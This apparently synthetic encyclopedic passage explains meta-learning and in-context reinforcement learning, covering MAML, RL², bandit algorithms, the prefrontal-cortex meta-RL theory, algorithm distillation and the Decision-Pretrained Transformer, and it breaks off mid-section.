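# Learning Algorithms Produced by Training: Meta-Learning and In-Context Reinforcement Learning

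## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to be learned?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which training produces a way of learning. In ordinary machine learning, a person writes the learning algorithm, a computer runs it on data, and the result is a system that does one job, such as labelling photographs or playing Go. In meta-learning, the result is a system that improves at new tasks by using a learned rule, a procedure that nobody wrote. When the system improves by trial and error, this is called meta-reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using learning that needs a lot of data to produce learning algorithms, or parts of them, that need little.

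The idea dates from the 1980s. It drew much wider attention after 2020, when large language models trained only to predict text turned out to pick up new tasks from a few examples in their input.

### Networks, weights and rewards

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable values, its weights. To train one, designers choose a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

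w ← w − α∇L(w)

Here L is the loss, ∇L(w) is its slope with respect to the weights, and α is the step size. After many updates, the designers usually freeze the weights, and the network keeps computing with them fixed. Learning through changes to the weights is called in-weights learning.

A network with frozen weights can still use information from earlier steps. A recurrent network does this through a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous state and the new input: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A transformer, the design behind today's language models, draws directly on a long stretch of earlier inputs. In both cases the output depends on the context, meaning the past inputs, actions and rewards that the network can use.

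Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the agent aims for a high total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent gathers its own data and learns nothing from actions it never tries, so it must divide its time between exploration, trying options whose value it does not know, and exploitation, taking the option that looks best so far.

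The bandit problem, named after the slot machine, isolates this conflict. Suppose one machine pays a coin with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.4, and the player knows neither probability. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If μ* is the best machine's average payoff and μ(aₜ) is the average payoff of the machine chosen at play t, regret after T plays is the sum of μ* − μ(aₜ) over those plays. A player who spends 20 of 100 plays on the worse machine has a regret of 20 × 0.3 = 6 coins. A player who explores too little and settles on the worse machine adds 30 coins of regret with every 100 plays from then on.

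### An algorithm as a map from history to action

A person might write this rule for the two machines: play each one ten times, then stay with whichever has paid more. Put as a function, the rule takes the list of plays and payoffs so far and returns the next play. Far more elaborate methods have the same form. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function f that maps the collected data D to a policy, and they include the exploratory policies that gathered D in the first place. Since the policy then picks an action, the two together make a single map from history to action:

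π(aₜ | s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₜ)

Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that depends on the whole history "effectively functions as an RL algorithm", because both take in the complete history and output an action.

This definition does not require weights to change. A small recurrent network could follow the ten-plays rule by keeping four numbers in its hidden state, the plays and the winnings for each machine, and using fixed weights to update these numbers and compare the totals. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) sketched a general way to convert a network whose weights change during learning into a recurrent network whose weights stay fixed. In an ordinary network with one connection, a learning algorithm computes the connection's new weight from its old weight, the input, the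 output and the error. A recurrent network can approximate that calculation, with the old weight circulating as a signal and a unit that multiplies the input by this signal replacing the connection. The original weight is then stored as activity, while the weights of the new network encode the learning algorithm.

The definition is broad enough to include a network that makes no sensible use of its history. Younger and colleagues accepted this, and called a recurrent network with random weights "a very inefficient learning machine". In the better cases, improvement justifies the word "learning". Moeini and colleagues look for performance that rises as information about the task accumulates in the context. When this happens with frozen weights, it is called in-context learning. It is also called in-context reinforcement learning if the information comes from the system's own actions and the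 resulting rewards.

In practice, the network must also receive its errors or rewards as input. In much of reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm receives the reward. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, points out that a network without access to its own errors or rewards cannot find a better way of using them.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

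Beck and colleagues use a robot cook to explain how a network acquires such a rule. Every home has a different kitchen, and training the robot from scratch in each one would take too long. Its early random movements could also be dangerous. The manufacturer instead trains it beforehand in many kitchens, perhaps simulated ones, and scores it on how well it cooks after a short time in each. This slow adjustment of the network's weights across kitchens is the outer loop, which people designed. When the robot opens drawers in a new home and remembers what was in them, it is running the inner loop, the fast adaptation to one task.

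The collection of training kitchens, with their frequencies, is the task distribution, and running the outer loop over it is meta-training. A series of episodes in the same kitchen makes up a trial. Meta-training repeatedly draws a task, lets the inner loop run for a trial, and changes the weights θ so as to raise

J(θ) = E[G(τ_K) + … + G(τ_H)]

where G(τ) is the discounted reward from an episode τ, H marks the end of the trial, K is the first episode that counts, and the average E runs over tasks and over what happens in them. The choice of K has visible effects on behaviour. If every episode counts, a robot that breaks plates while it explores pays for them at once. If the first few evenings are free, training favours bolder exploration. A designer can thus influence how the robot explores without writing a rule for exploration.

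*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an inner algorithm that runs in a recurrent network's changing activations, continues when the weights are frozen, and may have very different properties from the outer-loop algorithm that trained it. An engineer can therefore know all of the outer loop's code without knowing how the system will learn. Beck and colleagues add that meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and that a rule fitted to one set of tasks may work less well on others.

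Beck and colleagues treat a whole trial as one long episode in an environment with a hidden component, the identity of the task. The best policy then depends on everything observed so far, and the policy that does best on average over the task distribution, given those observations, is called Bayes-optimal. In this framing, learning a task and inferring a hidden fact are the same computation. Whether the robot learns the new home's kitchen or only works out which familiar kitchen it resembles is then mostly a question of wording. Still, a network that can only tell familiar tasks apart should fail out of distribution, on tasks unlike those in its training. Moeini and colleagues report this hypothesis as an explanation for the narrow success of early systems.

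### Where a learned rule can sit

Meta-training can produce a network's starting weights, an explicit rule for updating weights, or a network that learns through changes in its activations while its weights stay frozen.

The best-known method for learning starting weights is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), on a few examples from one task. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on fresh examples and changes the starting weights θ to reduce that loss. In one demonstration, each task was fitting a sine wave with its own height and phase. After meta-training, the network could adapt to a new wave from five points, and even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it recovered the curve in the other half. A network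 pretrained on all the waves together could not do this, because the training tasks paired the same input with contradictory outputs. On a harder test, sorting images into five new categories after one example of each, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, against 28.9% for ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. Meta-training produces the starting weights, but people wrote the procedure that updates them, so MAML's learning rule is only partly learned.

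More of the algorithm is learned when training produces an explicit update rule. A function with its own trainable parameters replaces the gradient descent formula and computes the changes to another network's weights. The learner's weights still change during the inner loop, but according to a rule learned in the outer loop.

With frozen weights, training supplies the entire inner procedure. What the system learns about the current task exists only in its hidden state or context, and is lost when these are cleared. RL², a 2016 method that trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning over whole trials, works this way. In Beck and colleagues' comparison with MAML, RL² can adapt after every step and directly approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, whereas MAML has to wait for complete episodes before it updates. But MAML's gradient step can, under certain conditions, keep learning on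 tasks outside the task distribution, and RL² has no such general-purpose procedure.

Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) note in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* that in a system like theirs, one cannot in general separate the stored model of the task from the algorithm that learns it.

### From a 1987 thesis to GPT-3

Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), that no small set of algorithms could capture learning. He held that a system should treat each problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and should then improve how it makes those improvements. He acknowledged in the abstract that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that the computers of the day were far too weak for one to be likely.

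Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed a more modest approach in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They treated the rule that changes a connection's strength as a function with adjustable parameters, and searched for good parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. The function is the same in many neurons and uses only local information. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the division into inner and outer loops to this work and to Schmidhuber's 1992 work.

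Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell then showed that gradient descent could find a complete learning algorithm inside a recurrent network. At each step, they gave the network a new input to an unknown function and the correct answer to the previous input. They withheld the current answer so that the network couldn't copy it. The function changed from time to time, so the network could keep its error low only by learning each new function quickly. Of the designs they compared, only the LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, succeeded. It learned a new two-input logical function in about ten steps, and a larger version with 5,373 weights learned a new quadratic function of two variables after about 35 examples.

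Two details of these experiments bear on how much control the designers had over the learned rule. First, the rule changed with the length of the training sequences. For one family of functions, going from 64 to 1,000 examples per function raised the learning time from 10 examples to 50, while the largest error left after learning fell from 0.07 to 0.05. Hochreiter and colleagues conclude that longer sequences give slower but more exact rules. The loss of speed is clearer than the gain in exactness, since the average error over the whole sequence went up. Second, the networks developed internal features that nobody had specified. Younger and colleagues thought it very difficult to extract the rule from the weights, but they could identify some of these features in the memory cells. The network for logical functions represented the sixteen possible functions in a four-digit binary code. The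 one for quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank as the sequence went on, which they believed gave early errors more influence.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, date the field's revival to the deep learning era, with its larger datasets and computers, and take MAML and RL² as the first landmarks. In all this work, researchers had arranged a set of tasks on which a model would do better by adapting. OpenAI instead trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, to predict the next piece of text. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that putting a few worked examples of a task into its input often improved its answers to new cases without changing any weights, and that larger models made better use of the examples. They named this effect in-context learning and described it as the inner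 loop of a process whose outer loop was the training on text. They left open whether the model learned tasks afresh or recognised ones from its training. Hoppmann and Scholz see the same difficulty in large models generally. These models now show abilities that researchers once had to engineer with special training schemes, and without exact definitions it is hard to judge which are genuine meta-learning.

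Some find meta-learning attractive because it leaves people less to design. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), if an environment demands certain properties of an agent, meta-learning will acquire them from data, without human ingenuity at every stage. Beck and colleagues are more guarded, saying that human effort moves from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and choosing the form that the learned parts can take. Those choices constrain the learning rule, as the length of a training sequence did in 2001, but they do not specify its steps, and the people who make them may be unable to tell what those steps are after training. In what sense, then, have designers specified how the system learns?

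## How does a network trained by reinforcement become a reinforcement learner itself?

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary recurrent network with an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm. Three choices turned the network into a learner: what it receives as input, when its memory is reset, and the period over which its rewards are counted.

### One trial, step by step

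Training begins with a task drawn at random from the task distribution, say a maze with a target hidden somewhere in it. The network acts, and after each action the environment returns a reward, a new state and a termination flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The network's next input combines all of these with the action it has just taken:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, dₜ)

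Here h is again the hidden state, and d is the flag. The network computes the probabilities of its next action from hₜ₊₁.

When an episode ends, the agent returns to a starting position in the same maze, but the hidden state carries over. The flag marks the jump as a restart, so the network can distinguish it from the result of its last move. After n episodes, the trial ends, and the training program clears the hidden state and draws a new maze. This schedule lets the network use its earlier attempts at a maze in later ones, while preventing it from starting a new maze with information from a previous one.

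In RL², every episode of the trial counts towards the outer loop's objective. Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. For the bandit tasks, they allowed up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. The trained inner loop had between 10 and 500 pulls to learn a new bandit.

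### What the hidden state has to carry

In a bandit each pull is an episode, and the state never changes, so the network can learn about the task only from its own actions and rewards. Suppose there are two machines, and each one's probability of paying a coin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After s wins and f losses on a machine, the best estimate of its probability is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 for an untried machine.

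The player pulls the left machine and wins, which raises that machine's estimate to 2/3. A second pull loses and returns the estimate to 1/2, the same as for the untried machine on the right. A network that stored only the two estimates could not distinguish the machines. But another pull on the left can move its estimate only to 3/5 or 2/5, while a pull on the right will move its estimate to 2/3 or 1/3. The player should try the right machine because it offers more information for the same expected payoff. For the network to act well, its hidden state must hold something equivalent to the four counts of the ten-plays rule. It must also hold some measure of how many pulls remain, since information gained on the last pull can't be used.

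The training objective contains no term for exploration. Exploration pays because the rewards of the whole trial count. Say that the left machine is now certain to pay with probability 0.55, and the right one is still untried. With one pull left, the left machine is the better choice, 0.55 against 0.5. With two pulls left, the player does better to start on the right. Half the time it pays, its estimate rises to 2/3, and the player stays. Otherwise the player goes back to the left. The expected total is

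0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

against 1.10 for two pulls on the left. The gain is tiny with two pulls and grows with more. Training on single pulls would favour weights that always take the higher estimate. Training on the trial's total favours weights that explore while there is time to use the result, and then exploit.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at nearly the same design at DeepMind. In one of their experiments, getting information meant giving up much more immediate reward. Of eleven machines, nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount encoding which machine paid 5. The position of the machine that paid 5 changed from trial to trial, and each trial lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the informative machine paid 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained network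 still pulled the informative machine first, then pulled the machine that paid 5 on all four remaining pulls, for an average of 20.55 per trial. Searching the other ten machines one by one would earn about 11.

The experiments also supported Schmidhuber's point about rewards as input. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward from the network's input, performance on their two-machine bandits fell to chance, even though the outer loop still used the same rewards to adjust the weights.

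### Against algorithms that people designed

Bandits have a long mathematical history, so there are strong hand-written algorithms to compare with.

The Gittins index assigns each machine a number computed from that machine's record alone, and the player pulls the machine with the highest number. The index can be read as the guaranteed payoff per pull that would be as attractive as the option of playing that machine, so it includes the value of what the player might learn. This rule is Bayes-optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards. Exact indices are hard to compute, so Duan and colleagues used the best-performing of several published approximations.

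UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payoff. In the version called UCB1, the player pulls the machine with the largest value of

μ̂ᵢ + c√(2 log t / Tᵢ)

where μ̂ᵢ is the estimated payoff of machine i, Tᵢ the number of times the player has pulled it, t the number of pulls so far, and c a constant that sets the size of the bonus. A neglected machine has a small Tᵢ, and its bonus grows until the player tries it again.

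Thompson sampling uses randomness to explore. Before each pull, it draws a plausible payoff probability for each machine, based on that machine's record, and chooses the machine with the highest draw. In the example above, with one win and one loss on the left machine and no pulls yet on the right, it would choose each machine half the time.

Duan and colleagues gave the Gittins and Thompson methods the true distribution of payoffs, and tuned the constants of the other rivals separately for each setting, so the comparison did not favour RL². These are the average total rewards over 1,000 bandit problems in six of their nine settings:

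| Machines | Pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 5 machines and 100 pulls, RL²'s lead of 78.7 to 78.3 is best treated as a tie. A learned rule can slightly outscore a famous algorithm in a short trial because most published methods aim for low regret over the very long run, while RL² was trained for exactly the number of pulls used in the test. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² was clearly behind. It closed about 88% of the gap between the scores of random play and the Gittins index, compared with 97% for UCB1.

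Wang and colleagues got a similar ranking from a small network of 48 LSTM units after 20,000 training trials of 100 pulls each. On two machines with independent payoffs, it had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins. That result averages the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so a typical run would probably do worse. They also trained networks on machines whose payoff probabilities always summed to 1, so each pull gave information about both machines. These networks learned to use that link and did about as well as Gittins, but the training made them worse on independent machines.

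Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where actions also change the state. They generated random environments with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. Over ten episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the next best method, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. RL² was still slightly ahead at 50 episodes, but by 100 it had fallen behind an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² led early on because it stopped exploring sooner. Ten episodes allow only 100 steps, far too few to learn where each of the 50 combinations of state and action leads and what reward it gives.

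### Locating the shortfall

The learned rule may have done worse in long trials because a recurrent network of this size could not keep track of 50 machines over 500 pulls. Alternatively, suitable weights may have existed, but the outer loop failed to find them.

Duan and colleagues tested these possibilities by imitation. They recorded the Gittins method's choices on many bandits and trained the same network architecture to reproduce them, using supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. On new bandits, this network performed as well as the Gittins method. The architecture could therefore carry out a strategy that good with frozen weights, and the problem was in the outer loop. Imitation gives the network much more guidance because it supplies a correct answer at every pull, whereas reinforcement learning has to work out from the rewards which of several hundred choices made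 the difference.

The test covered only the bandit. For the random environments, Duan and colleagues inferred the same cause because results worsened as trials got longer, and they thought that extremely long trials might also need a better architecture. Even so, the bandit result shows a limit on what designers specify. Their objective and task distribution determine which learning rule would be best, but the rule a network ends up with also depends on how close the training algorithm gets to that best rule. Nobody could have predicted the difference between 438.9 and 463.7 from the objective.

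Their maze experiment shows the same gap more clearly. The agent saw only images and was trained on two episodes in each small maze of five by five cells. In new mazes of that size, its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had found. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for five episodes, it did not improve further, and its later routes took between 42 and 44 steps. In mazes of nine by nine cells, its second route was as short as its first or shorter in 71.4% of cases, compared with 91.7% in the small mazes. It sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

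Wang and colleagues got the same result with a task from animal psychology. In 1949 Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and replaced both objects after several rounds. Practised monkeys guessed on the first round and chose correctly from the second round on. Wang and colleagues used photographs as the objects, and their best networks learned to do this too, even with photographs not used in training. But only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the best settings and the better of two architectures. Later researchers worked extensively on the outer loop and the architecture, and Hoppmann and Scholz trace that work from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, a much larger DeepMind system.

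### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

The learned rules described so far are better or worse versions of familiar ones. Wang and colleagues also asked whether a learned rule could differ in kind from the algorithm that trained the network.

Reinforcement learning methods divide roughly into two families. A model-free method records how well each action has turned out and repeats those that were rewarded. A model-based method learns how the environment works and uses this to plan ahead. Neuroscientists devised the two-step task to distinguish the two in people. The task starts with a choice between two actions. In Wang and colleagues' version, the first action leads to room A with probability 0.75 and to room B with probability 0.25, and the second action has these odds reversed. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the more rewarding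 room changes from trial to trial.

A reward after an unlikely transition distinguishes a simple model-free learner from a model-based one. Suppose the player takes the first action, which rarely leads to room B, but lands there and gets a reward. The model-free learner will repeat the first action because a reward followed it, while the model-based learner will switch to the second action because it is more likely to lead back to B. The outer loop in this experiment used a model-free algorithm, advantage actor-critic, but the trained network showed the model-based pattern with its weights frozen.

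Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, analyzed both the network's choices and its reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward. A model-based algorithm's predictions explained 89% of the variation in these errors, and adding a model-free algorithm's predictions explained almost nothing more.

The network's choices in the two-step task may involve no planning. Wang and colleagues warned in 2016 that other strategies can produce the same choices. For example, a player could infer which room is currently the good one and remember which action suits each case, without looking ahead. The 2018 analyses ruled out one such shortcut but not this one. The researchers therefore built a harder test, an environment of 32 states with fixed connections, where the rewards were arranged differently each time in one of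 more than a billion possible ways. The network received the arrangement as input, then had five steps to process it and five moves. On arrangements absent from training, it came close to the best possible score and beat an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward. This is better evidence of planning than the two-step task gives, although the network was told where the rewards were and did not have to find them by trial and error.

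The inner and outer algorithms also differed in speed. In the simple rule V ← V + α(r − V), the learning rate α sets how far the latest reward r moves the estimated value V. In a bandit task whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly, the network behaved as if α rose in the unstable periods, as it does in people, although nobody had written a rule for adjusting α. The network's effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the outer loop's, which was fixed at 0.00005. About 37% of the network's units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely lowered the effective learning rate, so they were part of the mechanism that set it.

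### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that brains work in the same way. On the standard theory, the chemical messenger dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which strengthens or weakens connections between neurons so that rewarded actions become more likely. Two sets of findings fit this theory badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent actions, rewards and values, as if the region contained a second reinforcement learning system. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect knowledge about the structure of a task that a simple model-free learner would not have.

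Their theory makes three assumptions. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about actions and rewards. Second, dopamine adjusts the connections in this network by model-free reinforcement learning. Third, animals face series of related tasks. If all three hold, dopamine acts as the outer loop and slowly produces a second learning algorithm that runs in the activity of the prefrontal network. DeepMind wrote in its announcement that dopamine's role "goes beyond just using reward to learn the value of past actions".

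To support the theory, Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated six groups of published findings with one simple network, including Harlow's monkeys, the two-step task and the changing learning rates. They aimed for qualitative matches and left out most of the brain's anatomy. The simulations show that one mechanism could produce all these effects, but they don't establish that it does. On Harlow's task, for instance, the published learning curves average only the 14 networks out of 50 that reached top performance. The theory also makes testable predictions. Disrupting dopamine signals early in training should hinder the development of model-based behaviour, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting the task's structure.

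Five years later, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) still called the evidence for the hypothesis scarce. Their experiment is the most direct test of it among the studies discussed here. Mice chose between two water spouts whose chances of giving a reward changed every 60 to 80 choices, and over weeks of training they became better at following these changes. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the researchers could block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen their connections. If the hypothesis is right, blocking the enzyme should interfere with the slow improvement over weeks but not with the fast adjustment from choice to choice.

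The results showed that slow learning needed changes in connections and fast learning needed ongoing activity, both in the same piece of cortex. Five mice learned more slowly than five controls when the enzyme was blocked in all 30 sessions. The same treatment on alternate days made no detectable difference in another five mice that were already expert. Silencing the region's activity during a single choice, however, largely abolished the influence of past rewards on that choice.

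Hattori and colleagues qualify the match, noting that they could not exclude plasticity that does not depend on this enzyme and that other brain regions take part in both kinds of learning. Their artificial networks also learned that a spout left alone for a while becomes more likely to hold water, which the mice did not seem to use. The experiment did not manipulate dopamine, so it did not test the claim that dopamine runs the outer loop. The mice also practised one task throughout, so the experiment tested learning on two timescales but not transfer to new problems.

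Neuroscientists have generally treated the theory as productive. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) presents it as a prominent example of how deep reinforcement learning can give insight into biological circuits, and counts the mouse experiment as further evidence. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) accept that the prefrontal cortex matters for meta-learning but describe the underlying circuits and computations as still poorly understood. They recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned that a feeding place runs low when they stay near it and recovers when they go elsewhere. Early on, a reward and a missed reward pushed the neurons' joint activity in opposite directions. Once the rats had learned the rule, the activity moved towards leaving after either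 outcome, although single neurons on average coded value no more strongly than before. Sun and colleagues read this as a change in how the network learns from rewards, which is what the theory requires. Their evidence is a correlation between recordings and behaviour, and showing that the altered activity causes the new strategy would require an intervention like the one in the mouse study.

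## Can a network pick up a learning algorithm by imitating another algorithm's training record?

Duan and colleagues' network matched the Gittins method on bandits by imitating its choices. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are harder to copy because they learn by changing a network's weights over thousands of episodes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can imitate these algorithms too, using only a record of an agent's observations, actions and rewards as it improved.

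### From training records to a learned rule

Algorithm distillation first uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, to train a separate agent on each of many tasks. The researchers save each agent's learning history, the full record of observations, actions and rewards from its first poor attempts to its last good ones, and do not use the agents again.

A transformer with weights θ then learns to predict the actions in these histories. Its loss is

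L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here n numbers the histories, oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ₋₁ is everything earlier in the history, and aₜ is the action the source agent took. An action adds 0.69 to the loss if the transformer gave it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the transformer gave it 0.9. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of its input length, so Laskin and colleagues trained on stretches of several episodes instead of whole histories.

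After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task and an empty context. The transformer chooses each action from its own predictions. The action and the resulting observation and reward are then added to the context, which keeps only the most recent steps.

The transformer receives rewards as input, but its loss does not include them. The outer loop of RL² makes rewarded actions more probable, whereas the transformer's training does this for every action the source agent took, good or bad. It is not obvious why this training should make the network better at anything.

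Imitation can teach the network to improve because the record keeps the source agent's episodes in order. Suppose the agent is searching for a hidden goal and reached it in 18, 16 and 15 steps in its last three episodes. The source algorithm keeps updating the agent's weights, so the next route in the record will probably be a little shorter. The network therefore gets a lower loss by predicting a slightly better policy than the one in its context, rather than repeating the average route of about 16 steps. When the network later acts on its predictions, its own improved episode enters the context, and the next prediction builds on it. Laskin and colleagues say that the network learns a "policy improvement operator".

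This argument has two requirements. The data must contain improvement, and the context must be long enough to reveal it.

### Dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can solve only by exploring. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and observes only its coordinates. An episode lasts 20 steps, and each step spent on the hidden goal cell earns a reward of 1. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives a single reward. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and receives a reward of 1 for each. The key and door can each be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 of these occurred in training. In Watermaze, the agent receives first-person images of a three-dimensional room and looks for a hidden platform that can be anywhere on the floor.

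The source algorithm for the grid tasks was A3C, an actor-critic method, which ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and produced 2,000 histories. For Watermaze, it was a version of DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, which ran 16 copies and produced 4,000 histories.

On new tasks, the frozen transformer improved from episode to episode in every environment. In the dark rooms it matched the final performance of RL² networks trained for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of their final performance. The source algorithm's final performance was slightly higher than the transformer's, but it needed separate weights for each task.

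To test whether the data must contain improvement, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer, with the same long contexts, only on the behaviour of expert agents. Its performance stayed flat or got worse in three of the four environments. It rose slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where a random starting position sometimes put the agent next to the key. Experts go straight to the goal, so their data contained no searching, but the network had to search at the start of a new task. Because the expert data lacked both improvement and exploration, this control does not show which of them the network needs.

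The prediction about context length held up better. In one of the grid environments, the transformer needed contexts of two to four episodes to become a near-optimal learner. The first signs of learning appeared with a context of about one episode, because at the start of a new episode the context still contained most of the previous one.

The number of training tasks also mattered. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn in context on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best.

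The transformer also learned from far less experience than its source algorithm, partly because of how the training histories were saved. A3C pools the experience of its 100 parallel agents in every update, but Laskin and colleagues saved each agent's history separately. Each history therefore shows one agent improving at a rate that required the experience of all 100, and the transformer learned to improve at that rate using only its own experience.

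They then removed this advantage by running A3C with a single agent, on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. They kept only every tenth episode of each history, which left 200. In the shortened record, an agent appears to make ten episodes' progress in one, and a transformer trained on such records again learned much faster than the source algorithm. Editing the training data had changed the speed of the learned rule. This speedup must have a limit, because a network cannot use information that its context lacks. But in these rooms one visit to the goal reveals where it is, while gradient descent needs many visits to change an agent's behaviour, so many episodes could be removed before reaching that limit.

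### The reversed bandit

Laskin and colleagues also tested what happens when the task distribution changes after training, using a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward in 95% of the training cases, and the even-numbered arms were more likely to in 95% of the test cases, so a habit of trying odd arms first would help in training but hurt in the test.

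UCB served as the source algorithm. The researchers scored each network on a scale where random play gets 0 and UCB gets 1. On bandits drawn from the training distribution, both the distilled transformer and RL² learned reliably. On the reversed bandits, the distilled transformer did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² failed to adapt. Replacing RL²'s LSTM with a transformer generally did not help, so the architecture does not explain the difference. The expert-only network did poorly in both conditions, although it beat random play on the training distribution.

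The training objectives may explain the difference. RL² learns from reward, and preferring odd arms earns more reward during training. UCB has no such preference because its choices depend only on how often it has pulled each arm and the rewards it received. A network must track the same quantities to predict UCB's choices well, and any added preference for odd arms would raise its loss.

The choice of source algorithm therefore gave designers some control over how the network would behave when conditions changed. An exact imitator of UCB is robust to such changes, but a learner that exploits the link between odd numbers and payoffs can outperform it as long as the link holds.

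The test was out of distribution only in how often each kind of task occurred, since bandits with good even arms made up 5% of the training cases. Because training included these bandits, the Bayes-optimal learner for the training distribution would have started with the odd arms and switched to the even ones after enough poor rewards. RL²'s failure to switch may therefore reflect outer-loop training that stopped short of the best rule, as in the long bandits of Duan and colleagues, as well as an objective that favours odd arms.

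### Records without a learner

The expert-only control did not settle whether the network needs a record of improvement. Later experiments show that it does not, as long as the training data supply good answers in some other way.

In the framework of *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), one algorithm collects the data in the context and another, the expert, provides the actions that the network learns to predict. Algorithm distillation uses the same algorithm for both jobs. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separated them. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, receives a set D of interactions with a task, which can come from random play, and a state s from the same task. It learns to predict the optimal action a* in that state, and its loss is the sum of

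−log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

over larger and larger portions Dⱼ of the data. The label is the best action for the task, however little the data in the context reveal about it.

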